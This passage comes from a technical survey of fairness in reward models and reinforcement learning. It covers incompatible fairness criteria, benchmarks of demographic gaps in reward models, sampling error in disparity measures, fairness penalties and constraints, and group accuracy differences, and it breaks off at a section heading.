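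For equalised odds, Choi and colleagues compare the groups' average p separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. This is much weaker than the usual definition, which conditions on the true outcome rather than on whether the model was right. For example, a model might rank 90% of A's pairs correctly and 60% of B's, with p equal to 0.8 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong in both groups. The equalised-odds gap is then zero, although the model's error rate is four times as high for B. There is a gap under demographic parity, since the average p is 0.76 for A and 0.64 for B.

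The paper's conditional parity measure compares the groups' average p among people with the same value of an unrestricted attribute, such as age. The paper calls this "counterfactual fairness", but that term usually refers to a causal test of whether a prediction would change if the person had belonged to another group.

### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider systems that estimate each person's probability of having some property, such as being likely to repay a loan. They examine three conditions:

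- *Calibration within groups*: among the members of a group who get a score of 80%, 80% have the property.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the property get the same average score in each group.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not have it also get the same average score in each group.

They prove that a system can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal *base rates*, meaning that the same share of each group has the property.

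The reason is short. Let b be a group's base rate, and let x and y be the average scores of members with and without the property. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to b, so

$$b\,x + (1-b)\,y = b, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

If two groups have different base rates, the right side differs between them, so x and y cannot both be the same across the groups unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

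Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no decisions:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that the system wrongly accepts. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of positive cases that it misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted cases that are really positive. As an example, suppose an automatic checker approves a chatbot's answers before users see them, and the chatbot produces fewer good answers for group B:

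| Out of 100 answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 50 | 20 |
| Good answers approved | 40 | 16 |
| Bad answers approved | 10 | 4 |
| Approved answers that are good | 80% | 80% |
| Good answers that the checker approves | 80% | 80% |
| Bad answers that the checker approves | 20% | 5% |

An approved answer is equally likely to be good in both groups, but a bad answer is four times as likely to be approved in group A as in group B. To equalise the approval rate for bad answers at 20% without rejecting more good answers, the checker would have to approve 16 of group B's bad answers. Only half of the approved answers in group B would then be good.

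This research was prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated for both races. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found both claims broadly correct. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, equal predictive value and equal miss rates imply a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Changing the cutoff does not generally solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives at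 every shared cutoff.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that exact equality is the wrong test, citing experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied several conflicting criteria at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly satisfying all three conditions of their theorem requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These findings are compatible because the size of the conflict depends on the base rates. If 45% of B's answers were good instead of 20%, the checker would approve 16.4% of B's bad answers, compared with 20% of A's, a gap many people would accept. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends checking the base rates before enforcing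 demographic parity.

These theorems matter most when a reward depends on an absolute judgement, such as whether an answer is good enough to show. They matter less for preference pairs, because if the order of the two responses is random, the first one is preferred half the time in every group, which makes the base rates equal. For these pairs, the obstacle to parity is that some groups' choices are harder to predict, as with the raters who agree only 60% of the time.

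### A benchmark of eight reward models

Song and colleagues tested whether existing reward models satisfy demographic parity. They treated eight academic disciplines as occupational groups: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. For each discipline, they collected 2,000 papers from an online archive. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's actual abstract. Since experts wrote all the abstracts, the researchers reasoned that a fair reward model should give every discipline the same average score.

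The eight models came from RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models by how often they prefer the better of two responses. An F-statistic compares the variation in scores between disciplines with the variation within them, and would be close to 1 if discipline made no difference. A further test compared each of the 28 pairs of disciplines. The normalised gap is the largest difference between two disciplines' averages, divided by the overall average score.

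| Reward model | RewardBench rank | F-statistic | Pairs that differ significantly | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2 | 70 | 23 | 9.78% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 8 | 135 | 23 | 82.09% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 16 | 156 | 24 | 39.53% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 12 | 233 | 26 | −111.52% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 270 | 25 | 110.63% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b | 19 | 385 | 25 | 262.89% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 428 | 24 | 12.49% |
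| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 518 | 26 | 87.46% |

Song and colleagues conclude that all eight models are unfair to a statistically significant degree and that the best reward models are also the fairest. The differences between disciplines are real, but with 16,000 abstracts, they would be statistically significant even if discipline explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The share that discipline explains, which can be calculated from the F-statistics, is a better measure of their size. It ranges from 3% for ArmoRM to 18% for Mistral-RM-for-RAFT.

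The second conclusion depends on the normalised gap, which is not a sound measure for these models. Suppose a reward model gives two disciplines average scores of 2 and 3. The gap is 1 and the mean is 2.5, so the normalised gap, which is the gap divided by the mean, is 40%. Subtracting 2.4 from every score raises it to 1,000%, and subtracting 5 instead makes it −40%. Neither change affects the model's predicted preferences. The negative value for FsfairX means only that its average score is below zero.

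Shifting or rescaling all of a model's scores doesn't change its F-statistic, so the F-statistic is better for comparing models tested on the same abstracts. By that measure, ArmoRM is still the fairest, but Nemotron falls from second best to second worst. This puts the top two models on RewardBench near opposite ends of the fairness ranking, which leaves little support for the idea that better reward models are fairer. Both models were trained on numerical ratings, which may explain why their average scores are large compared with the gaps between groups.

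Another option is to divide the gap by the standard deviation of the model's scores. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) does this when it compares how ten reward models score word fragments from standard American English and from five dialects. Without this step, the models with the widest range of scores would dominate the combined result.

The abstracts may also not have been equally good responses to the prompts. Disciplines differ in how long their abstracts are and how many formulas they contain, and these differences may affect a reward model's scores. Nemotron's average scores for the disciplines correlated with those of five other models at 0.82 to 0.99, which Song and colleagues take as a sign of systemic bias. The scores would also correlate if they reflected real differences between the texts. Three of the five models also come from overlapping research teams, and the other two models tested,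 Eurus and ArmoRM, correlated negatively with Nemotron.

### Whether these gaps affect a trained model

If a reward model scores every answer to an economics question one point lower than an equally good answer to a physics question, the difference cancels out in standard training and has no effect on the finished language model. A reward model that is worse at choosing between answers in economics would affect training, but Song and colleagues scored only one response per prompt, so their data don't measure this. A difference in the spread of scores would also affect training. If the scores for economics answers are closer together, the drift penalty keeps the language model nearer to its starting behaviour on those questions.

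The gaps can matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to keep only the highest-scoring examples in a training set. Suppose two disciplines have the same number of responses and bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, but their averages differ by half a standard deviation. A filter that keeps the top 30% of all responses would keep about 39% from the higher-scoring discipline and 21% from the other.

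Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% of all responses with the highest reward-model scores. They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, and filtered again. The ranking of responses to each prompt stayed the same, but 23% to 50% of the selected responses changed, depending on the reward model. The average helpfulness of the selection, rated by humans from 0 to 4, fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for the six main models.

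Differences in average score between prompts can change what a language model learns, but they also partly reflect real differences in quality. A developer who forced every discipline to have the same average score would risk discarding good examples along with the bias.

Using average reward as a group's utility is also risky because part of the gap between two groups may be a constant that comes from their prompts. No change in the answers can remove that constant. A penalty on the gap would still push the model to close it, and one way to do so is to give worse answers to the group with higher scores.

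### Errors from small samples

A designer usually estimates a group's utility from a sample. If individual benefits have a standard deviation of s, the average over n users has a *standard error* of s/√n and falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. Suppose the designer samples 1,000 users at random and gets 800 from A and 200 from B, and s is 3 in both groups. Under R, the estimates would be about 8 ± 0.2 for A and 4 ± 0.4 for B, so the estimated gap would be 4 ± 0.5. This is too imprecise to tell whether R meets a 4-point limit. Sampling 500 users from each group would reduce the uncertainty in the gap to about ±0.4 without increasing the total number of users sampled.

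With many groups, sampling error also produces apparent disparities where none exist. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for everybody and is tested on 5,000 people. If they are divided into two equal groups, the observed gap averages about 0.9 percentage points. With ten groups, the largest gap averages about 5.5 points, and with 100 groups of 50 people it averages about 28 points. A perfectly fair model would then fail the usual limit of 0.1, or 10 points. The model would appear to be right only about 65% of the time for the worst group, so a designer using maximin would redirect training towards whichever group had the unluckiest sample.

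Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all six disparity indices they examined are biased upward, including the largest gap, the ratio, the variance and the generalised entropy index. This bias makes comparisons between attributes misleading. A model may look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because the language groups are smaller. Errors in assigning people to groups can hide a gap, but the two problems do not reliably cancel.

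On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so subtracting that mean corrects the estimate. Measuring the uncertainty of the result is harder. A common method, the *bootstrap*, repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the index each time, but this adds a second layer of sampling error. In 1,000 simulations with 100 equally served groups, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after the mean squared standard error was subtracted. Subtracting roughly twice as much, to allow for both layers of error, gave intervals that contained zero at least 99% of the time.

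Lum and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's ability to identify high earners differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. This does not show that the model was fair, because the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and a large difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

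Some analysts leave out small groups to get steadier results. Narla tested a standard fairness correction on 14 combinations of model and dataset with large disparities, and it failed to reduce the disparity in five. All five failures reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the decision thresholds on separate data. Setting a minimum size is a useful way to check whether tiny groups are causing a result. But a permanent minimum excludes people who may already be badly served, which Lum and colleagues warn against.

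### What to report

A single index leaves out too much for a reader to judge a policy. A fairness index of 0.9 could mean that A gets 8 and B gets 4, that B gets 8 and A gets 4, or that they get 0.8 and 0.4. Reporting each group's level, with its sample size and uncertainty, separates these cases and exposes levelling down:

| Policy R | Users sampled | Average benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
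| Group A | 800 | 8.0 | 7.8 to 8.2 |
| Group B | 200 | 4.0 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Gap | | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

When there are too many groups to compare by eye, the designer can report an index alongside these figures, provided they correct it for sampling error and state what zero benefit and one unit of benefit mean. For a small group, the interval may be so wide that the designer can justifiably conclude only that they need more data from its members.

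## Writing fairness into the reward of a system that acts over time

Once a designer can measure each group's benefit and the gap between groups, they can use both in training. They can subtract a penalty from the reward, set a limit on the gap, or maximise a welfare function instead of the average. If the system serves the same people repeatedly, the reward also has to account for who has already benefited and who has stopped using the service.

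### Penalising the gap

A simple fairness penalty takes the average benefit over all users and subtracts the gap between the groups, multiplied by a weight λ:

$$W_\lambda = \sum_i p_i u_i - \lambda\,|u_A - u_B|$$

| λ | P | Q | R | L | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 3.0 | P |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 3.0 | R |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | Q |
| 3 | −10.2 | 2.8 | −4.8 | 3.0 | L |

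Policy P scores highest if λ is below 0.3, R if it is between 0.3 and about 0.47, Q from there to 2.8, and L above 2.8. The weight λ is the number of points of average benefit that the designer would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Moving from P to R lowers the average by 0.6 and the gap by 2, a loss of 0.3 points of average benefit for each point the gap narrows. The loss is about 0.47 per point when moving from R to Q, and 2.8 when moving from Q to L.

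A value of λ means little unless the reader knows which measure it multiplies. If the designer penalises the Gini index instead of the gap, the switch from P to R comes at λ = 7.2 rather than 0.3. The designer also can't easily predict how large a gap a given λ will leave. Reuel and Ma note that programmers who build a disparity measure into the reward cannot precisely control how fair the outcomes are.

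### Setting a limit on the gap

A constraint reverses the problem. The designer chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and training finds the price. A common method keeps the penalty but adjusts λ as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{gap} - \varepsilon)\}$$

The weight λ rises while the gap is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a speed set by η. If the limit is 4, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0, training first selects P. P's gap of 6 exceeds the limit by 2, so λ rises to 0.2 and then to 0.4. Training then selects R, whose gap is exactly 4, and λ stops changing.

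With a limit of 2, λ eventually cycles through 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 without settling, which selects Q twice and then R once. The gap averages 2 over the cycle, but a developer who stops training while R is selected will release a system whose gap is twice the limit.

In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) apply this method to teams of learning agents. They allow each agent's outcome to lie within a band around the team's average, and measure how much of the excess outside the band would have to move between agents to equalize it. They report that the constraint cut this measure by about 20% to 60% with little or no loss of total reward. Low caps on λ left the inequity high, while raising the cap above about 12 to 15 brought little further improvement.

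The detailed results are less impressive. In one test, four agents shared a server. Adding the constraint to a training method called COMA cut inequity from 17.6 to 10.5 and server use from 98% to 95%, but the worst-served agent still got only 0.03, compared with 0.61 for the best-served. With another method, the constraint raised server use from 35% to 78% and inequity from 0.05 to 9.08. Nguyen and colleagues point out that inequality is trivially low when a system achieves very little.

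Their measure also does not work for two groups. Two groups are always equally far from their average, so they have equal shares of the excess, and the measure is zero even for P. A designer could use the same training method with the plain gap instead.

A penalty limits how much reward the designer gives up for each one-point reduction in the gap, but it doesn't limit the gap that remains. A constraint does limit the gap, however much reward must be given up to meet it. If the designer has to choose a single policy from the table, any limit below 1 on the gap rules out every policy except L.

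### Levelling down

Policy L wins for large λ even though both groups are better off under Q. Writing out the score for policies that favour A shows when the penalty rewards levelling down:

$$W_\lambda = (0.8 - \lambda)\,u_A + (0.2 + \lambda)\,u_B$$

Once λ is above 0.8, A's utility has a negative weight, so any loss to A raises the score. L does not win until λ reaches 2.8, but only because Q is available. If the choice were between P and L, L would win from 0.8. This is a practical risk because it is usually easier to make a service worse for one group than better for another.

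The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this problem as an objection to egalitarianism in a 1991 lecture, "Equality or Priority?". If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level must be an improvement in one respect, although nobody gains from it. Many people find that hard to believe. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, arguing that many fairness methods reach equality by performing worse for the better-off group. In medicine, this could mean missing more cases of a disease. Hu and Chen (2020) show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that tightening a parity constraint on a classifier can make both groups worse off.

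Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that equality is one value among several, so a loss that helps nobody can be better in one respect but worse overall. A penalty with a moderate λ fits this view because it weighs equality against benefit. On this view, the penalty itself is acceptable, but λ = 3 is too large. This is a good defence of caring about the gap, but the designer still has to work out which values of λ are too large.

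When groups compete for the same good, a loss to A can help B. If a chatbot writes job applications, for example, worse letters for A improve B's chances of getting the job. But a correct measure of B's utility would already include that gain, so competition gives no reason to lower A's benefit when B's stays the same.

The safest remedy is a score that rises with every group's utility. For the penalty above, this requires λ to be below the better-off group's share of users. If B might become the better-off group, the limit is 0.2, and below that the penalty still selects P, so it has no effect on the choice. Counting each group once raises the limit to 0.5. Below that limit, the penalised average equals generalised Gini welfare with weights of 0.5 + λ for the worse-off group and 0.5 − λ for the better-off group. It selects R for λ up to about 0.17 and Q for higher values, and it never selects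 L.

A designer who prefers to keep a heavier penalty can add floors. Requiring at least 5 for A and 4 for B excludes P and L whatever the value of λ. The designer can also use a Pareto check, which discards any policy if an available alternative is better for some group and worse for none. The check removes only L from the table. It is less reliable for a language model, because developers can compare only the models they have trained, and an untried model may be better for everybody.

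### Fair-PPO

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested a penalty of this kind. They added it to PPO, a widely used training algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, and called the result Fair-PPO. In the published version, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract λ times the following term from PPO's objective:

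$$L_{\text{fair}} = \alpha\,\big|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0\big| + \beta\,\big|\bar V_1 - \bar V_0\big|$$

Here Ḡ is a group's average total reward in the last episode, and V̄ is the average future reward that the system predicts for the group. The weight α sets the penalty for disparities that have already happened, and β sets the penalty for predicted ones.

The 2025 version used Allelopathic Harvest, a simulated game in which agents plant, ripen and eat berries. Half the agents can move only every other turn, and the penalty compares these impaired agents with the rest. The researchers varied the weights α and β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The best combinations cut the gap by 50% to 60%, but higher weights did not reliably make the policy fairer.

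The fairest policy also cut the rewards of unimpaired agents by 56% and those of impaired agents by 53%. La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a comparable sacrifice by both groups, but it is also a measured case of levelling down, since the agents the penalty should have helped lost more than half of their reward. The gap between the groups narrowed mostly because rewards fell for both. If unimpaired agents had started with a reward of 10 and impaired agents with 5, they would have ended with 4.4 and 2.35. The gap would have shrunk by 59%, but the ratio would have improved only from 0.50 to 0.53.

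A penalty does not always reduce rewards this much. Another version of the penalty compared games in which every agent was impaired with games in which none was. One of the resulting policies raised rewards by 5% for unimpaired agents and 18% for impaired ones, though it left more unfairness than the policies that reduced rewards more.

The 2026 version adds HospitalSim, a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three learning agents choose wards for patients, send escorts to those with impaired mobility, and move doctors between wards. The gap is the difference in reward between patients with and without an impairment. The comparison includes the earlier methods FEN, which switches between an efficient policy and fairer ones, and SOTO, which maximises a welfare function.

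| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The last Fair-PPO setting has the smallest gap, but SOTO treats three and a half times as many patients. Impaired patients may well have been better off under SOTO, though the paper does not give each group's level of reward. The penalty's effect on the number of patients treated is also uncertain. In another set of the paper's results, ordinary PPO treated only 63.9 patients a day, so differences between training runs may explain the fall from 106 to 69.

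### Why a fair policy may need a memory

People usually care about what they get from a service over weeks or months, so adding up a fairness score for each step can give the wrong answer. Suppose a recommender gives group A 10 units of benefit and group B nothing on one day, and the reverse on the next. The daily maximin score, which is the benefit to the worse-off group, is 0 on both days and adds up to 0, even though each group gets 10 units over the two days.

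*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives a similar example. After the first step, group A has 10 and group B has 0. In the second step, the system can give 10 to B or 5 to each group. The table shows the generalised Gini welfare of both options, with a weight of 0.8 for the worse-off group and 0.2 for the other.

| Second step | Score of this step alone | Totals for A and B | Score of the totals |
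|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to B | 2 | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| 5 to each | 5 | 15 and 5 | 7 |

Giving everything to B in the last step is fairer once the first step counts, although the equal split looks fairer on its own. The standard way of planning ahead finds the best last step and works backwards. That method fails here because the best last step depends on what came before.

A system that can work out in advance who will benefit first can plan around it, but memory matters when the first benefit is random. Fan and colleagues describe a case with n users in which chance first gives one of them a benefit of 1. The policy must then give 1 to every user but one. If it remembers who benefited first, it leaves that user out, everyone ends with 1, and Nash welfare (here the nth root of the product of the users' benefits) is 1. A policy without memory leaves out the right user only one time in n. Otherwise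 somebody ends with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so the policy's expected welfare is 1/n, or 0.1 with ten users.

The loss disappears if the designer maximises the welfare of expected utilities instead. A policy that leaves out a user at random gives everyone an expected total of 1, even without a memory. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that, for this objective, some best policy always depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose at random. The choice between fair chances and fair results therefore also determines whether the system needs to keep records.

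One way to supply the memory is to add each group's running total to the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues show that the reward for a step can then be the increase in welfare that it causes:

$$\tilde r_t = W(R_t + r_t) - W(R_t)$$

R is the vector of running totals and r is the vector of new benefits. In the two-step example, the first step raises welfare from 0 to 2. Giving B 10 then raises it by 8, for a final score of 10, while the equal split raises it by 5, for a final score of 7. Any algorithm that maximises total reward will therefore give the 10 to B. The method maximises expected welfare, although the same paper argues for maximising the welfare of expected utilities.

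To keep running totals, the system must know which group benefits at each step, so a chatbot usually needs to know the user's group during use. The designer must also decide when to reset the totals. A music service that resets them every month can neglect group B for three weeks and make up for it in the fourth.

### Training on a welfare function

Policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO, estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the expected reward, and then change the policy in the direction that raises it. For generalised Gini welfare of expected utilities, that direction is a weighted sum of the directions for the separate groups:

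$$\nabla_\theta W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{\text{rank}(i)}\, \nabla_\theta\, u_i(\pi_\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and the worst-off group has rank 1. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted three standard algorithms to this objective. In each update, the system estimates every group's utility, ranks the groups and applies the weights. Suppose group B is worse off and has weight 0.7, group A has weight 0.3, and an action would give B 2 more utility than usual and A 3 less. The action scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so training makes it more likely. With equal weights it would score −0.5, and training would make it less likely. If B later overtakes A, the weights swap, which avoids the delivery company's problem of neglecting one place after another.

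When each conversation serves one user, a designer can get the same effect by multiplying the user's reward by their group's weight divided by the group's share of users. In the example, the multiplier is 3.5 for B and 0.375 for A, so a few unusual conversations with members of B can strongly influence training.

Fan and colleagues prove that expected Nash welfare is hard to maximise by treating the division of indivisible items as a reinforcement learning problem, where each step presents one item and the action is choosing who gets it. A good general method for maximising expected Nash welfare would therefore also solve the division problem, which computer scientists had already shown to be intractable.

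One practical method modifies Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward for each action in each state, so that it stores a separate estimate for each user. It adds these estimates to each user's running total of reward and picks the action whose resulting totals give the highest welfare. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, the method achieved higher Nash welfare than either the best set of fixed weights or a version that ignored the running totals. Learning took longer when there were more routes.

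The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. The proof that the estimates converge depends on small changes in them having only small effects on the next update, which isn't true when two actions are nearly tied. If the estimates are (4, 1) for one action and (1, 4) for the other, a tiny change can switch which pair the update uses. Fan and colleagues also say that convergence would not guarantee the best policy.

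Two methods from 2026 build on this work. Siddique, Li and Cao train one network that works for many sets of welfare weights, so users of the system can choose the weights later. One of their tests simulated protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, with the two species as the groups. Adding running totals raised welfare, and letting the policy choose at random raised it further.

Siddique, Li and colleagues leave a finished policy unchanged and steer it during use. A small separate network estimates how much each action would add to welfare, given the running totals. The system then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by an exponential of that estimate, which is the same form as the best policy under the drift penalty. Steering worked well in the otter simulation, where it protected the rarer species better than ordinary training did. It did little in a harvesting game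 with four crops as the groups:

| Method | Total reward | Reward from the worst-served crop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO with steering | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO trained on generalised Gini welfare | 483 | 52.12 |

Training on the welfare function helped the worst-served crop far more, but reduced the total reward by 31%. One likely reason for the larger improvement is that ordinary PPO had almost stopped collecting the neglected crops, and multiplying a probability close to zero leaves it close to zero. Direct training was also unreliable. With A2C, another standard algorithm, the same welfare function left the worst-served crop at 0.00.

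### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) analyse the loop in which badly served users leave and their group then counts for less in the average. In terms of benefit, their model is

$$n_i(t+1) = n_i(t)\,\nu(u_i) + b_i$$

where nᵢ is the number of users in group i, ν is the share who stay, and bᵢ is the number who join.

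Suppose 80 people from A and 20 from B join the example service each month, and the share of each group that stays from one month to the next is a tenth of the group's utility. Under R, 80% of A and 40% of B stay. Group A settles at 80/0.2 = 400 users and B at 20/0.6 ≈ 33. B then makes up 7.7% of users, although it supplies 20% of new users.

This can undo a fairness penalty. With λ = 0.4, the penalised average selects R at launch. Once B's share has fallen to 7.7%, the average gives B much less weight. P now scores 6.14 and R scores 6.09, so retraining on current users with the same λ selects P. B's share then falls to 3.4%.

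Planning further ahead does not solve the problem, because members of A also leave if the service gets worse for them. In the long run, the total monthly benefit is about 7,300 under P, 3,300 under R and 1,400 under Q. A system that correctly predicted every departure and maximised this total would favour P even more strongly.

A designer can stop the loop by fixing the groups' shares in advance or by counting each group once. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels and minimises the average error under the least favourable reweighting of users, within limits, so a group the system serves badly automatically gains weight. In a test of text autocompletion, this improved the satisfaction of users who wrote African American English. But the extra weight goes to whoever has the largest errors, including people whose data are simply noisy.

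In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), Zhang, Khalili and colleagues later showed that a system can satisfy a common fairness criterion at every step while one group shrinks until it disappears. They conclude that the criterion has to match the reason people leave. If members of group B leave because they get wrong answers, for example, showing them as many answers as group A sees will not keep them.

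### Fair decisions with harmful effects

A decision can also change the people it affects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, using loans as their main example. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it can expect a profit only if that chance is above 80%.

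Applicants between these two levels would benefit from loans that the lender refuses, so a rule that increases lending to a disadvantaged group can help them. But if the rule requires equal approval rates and few members of the group have a chance of repaying above two thirds, the lender has to approve people below that level. A person with a 50% chance of repaying loses 37.5 credit score points on average. The lender satisfies the rule, but the group's scores fall afterwards. Liu, Dean and colleagues show that such rules can raise or lower the group's average score, depending on how much extra lending they cause.

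Their analysis covers a single round of decisions. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, simulated lending and other decisions over many rounds and found that a single-step analysis can give an incomplete picture of the long-term effects. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021) address this in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* by applying the fairness constraint to the benefit people accumulate over time. For a tutor, that would mean comparing what pupils in each group have learned by the end of the year rather than how many exercises they got this week. The designer must then reliably predict how pupils will respond to the exercises, and these predictions are likely to be worst for groups with little data.

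## Training a reward model that is equally accurate for every group

Chatbot designers usually rely on a reward model to predict what users want, so a group gets worse service if the model predicts its preferences badly. Suppose a chatbot writes two answers to every prompt and shows the one with the higher score. If the reward model ranks 90% of group A's pairs correctly but only 60% of group B's, members of B see the answer they like less 40% of the time, compared with 10% for members of A. Choosing at random would give 50%. Giving B a larger weight in the welfare function doesn't correct the model's rankings of B's pairs.

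### Gaps in existing reward models

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine public reward models on PRISM. They measured how often each model ranked two responses in the same order as the participant who had rated them, and compared these agreement rates across groups. Depending on the model, the largest gap between groups was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender (men, women and non-binary participants), 2.7 to 8.1 points for location, and 7.8 to 16.1 points for religion.

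The largest gap between religious groups exaggerates the disparity because some of the groups are small. One model's gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant. The differences by location are better established, since they were significant for eight of the nine models. However, the test overstates the certainty of these differences because it treats every comparison as independent, although each participant supplied many.

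By contrast, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports a personalised reward model whose accuracy on PRISM was 65.21% when each user group counted equally and 65.32% when each comparison did, although the groups ranged from 18 to 930 comparisons. This suggests that the model was no less accurate, on average, for small groups than for large ones, but it doesn't rule out large gaps between groups of similar size.

### Why some preferences are harder to learn

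A group that supplies few comparisons gives the reward model little to learn from. Disagreement within a group also limits accuracy. If only 60% of a group's raters prefer the more popular response in each pair, a model that makes one prediction for the whole group can match at most 60% of their choices, however much data it has.

The training objective adds a further problem when groups disagree. Each recorded choice pushes the scores towards that choice, with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose everyone in A prefers the direct answer in a pair, everyone in B prefers the detailed one, and A supplies 80% of the data. The pushes balance when

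$$0.8\,(1-p) = 0.2\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.8$$

where p is now the probability of the direct answer. The model ranks this pair correctly for all of A and wrongly for all of B, even though every comparison counted once.

Telling the reward model who is asking should help, because it could then score the same answer differently for different users. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users. On the Personal-LLM dataset, it simulated 100 users who each weighted the scores of ten existing reward models differently. A user's *support rate* is how often the other users would make the same choices, and the 15 users with the lowest rates formed the minority. On a second dataset, DSP, 500 users each preferred one of five styles of answer. The academic style was preferred by 60% of users, the business style by 25%, and each of three minority styles by 5%.

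On Personal-LLM, the plain reward model, which received no information about the user, predicted 56.67% of the minority's choices. Two personalised methods did worse, at 50.33% and 34.00%. A third, P-RLHF, which learns a list of numbers to represent each user, predicted 70.33% of the minority's choices and 89.29% of the majority's. User information therefore narrowed the gap in only one of the three personalised methods.

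Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the training data. All users share the parameters that turn information about a user into a score. Majority users supply most of the updates to those parameters, and their updates agree with one another more often. With 20 training pairs per user, a minority user provides little evidence of how their scores should differ from everyone else's.

Training a separate reward model for each user can preserve preferences that differ from the majority's. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of response pairs. A single reward model for all users failed to capture this user's preferences, a personalised model captured them partly, and a separate model preserved them. But fitting reward models to individuals lowered their scores on safety and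 reasoning tests by up to 20%.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the simulations. Dong and colleagues also tested the methods on five real annotators' comparisons of text summaries, where nearly all of them performed about equally well. The majority vote matched 81% to 87% of each annotator's choices, so personalisation could improve little on it.

### Constraining the gap during training

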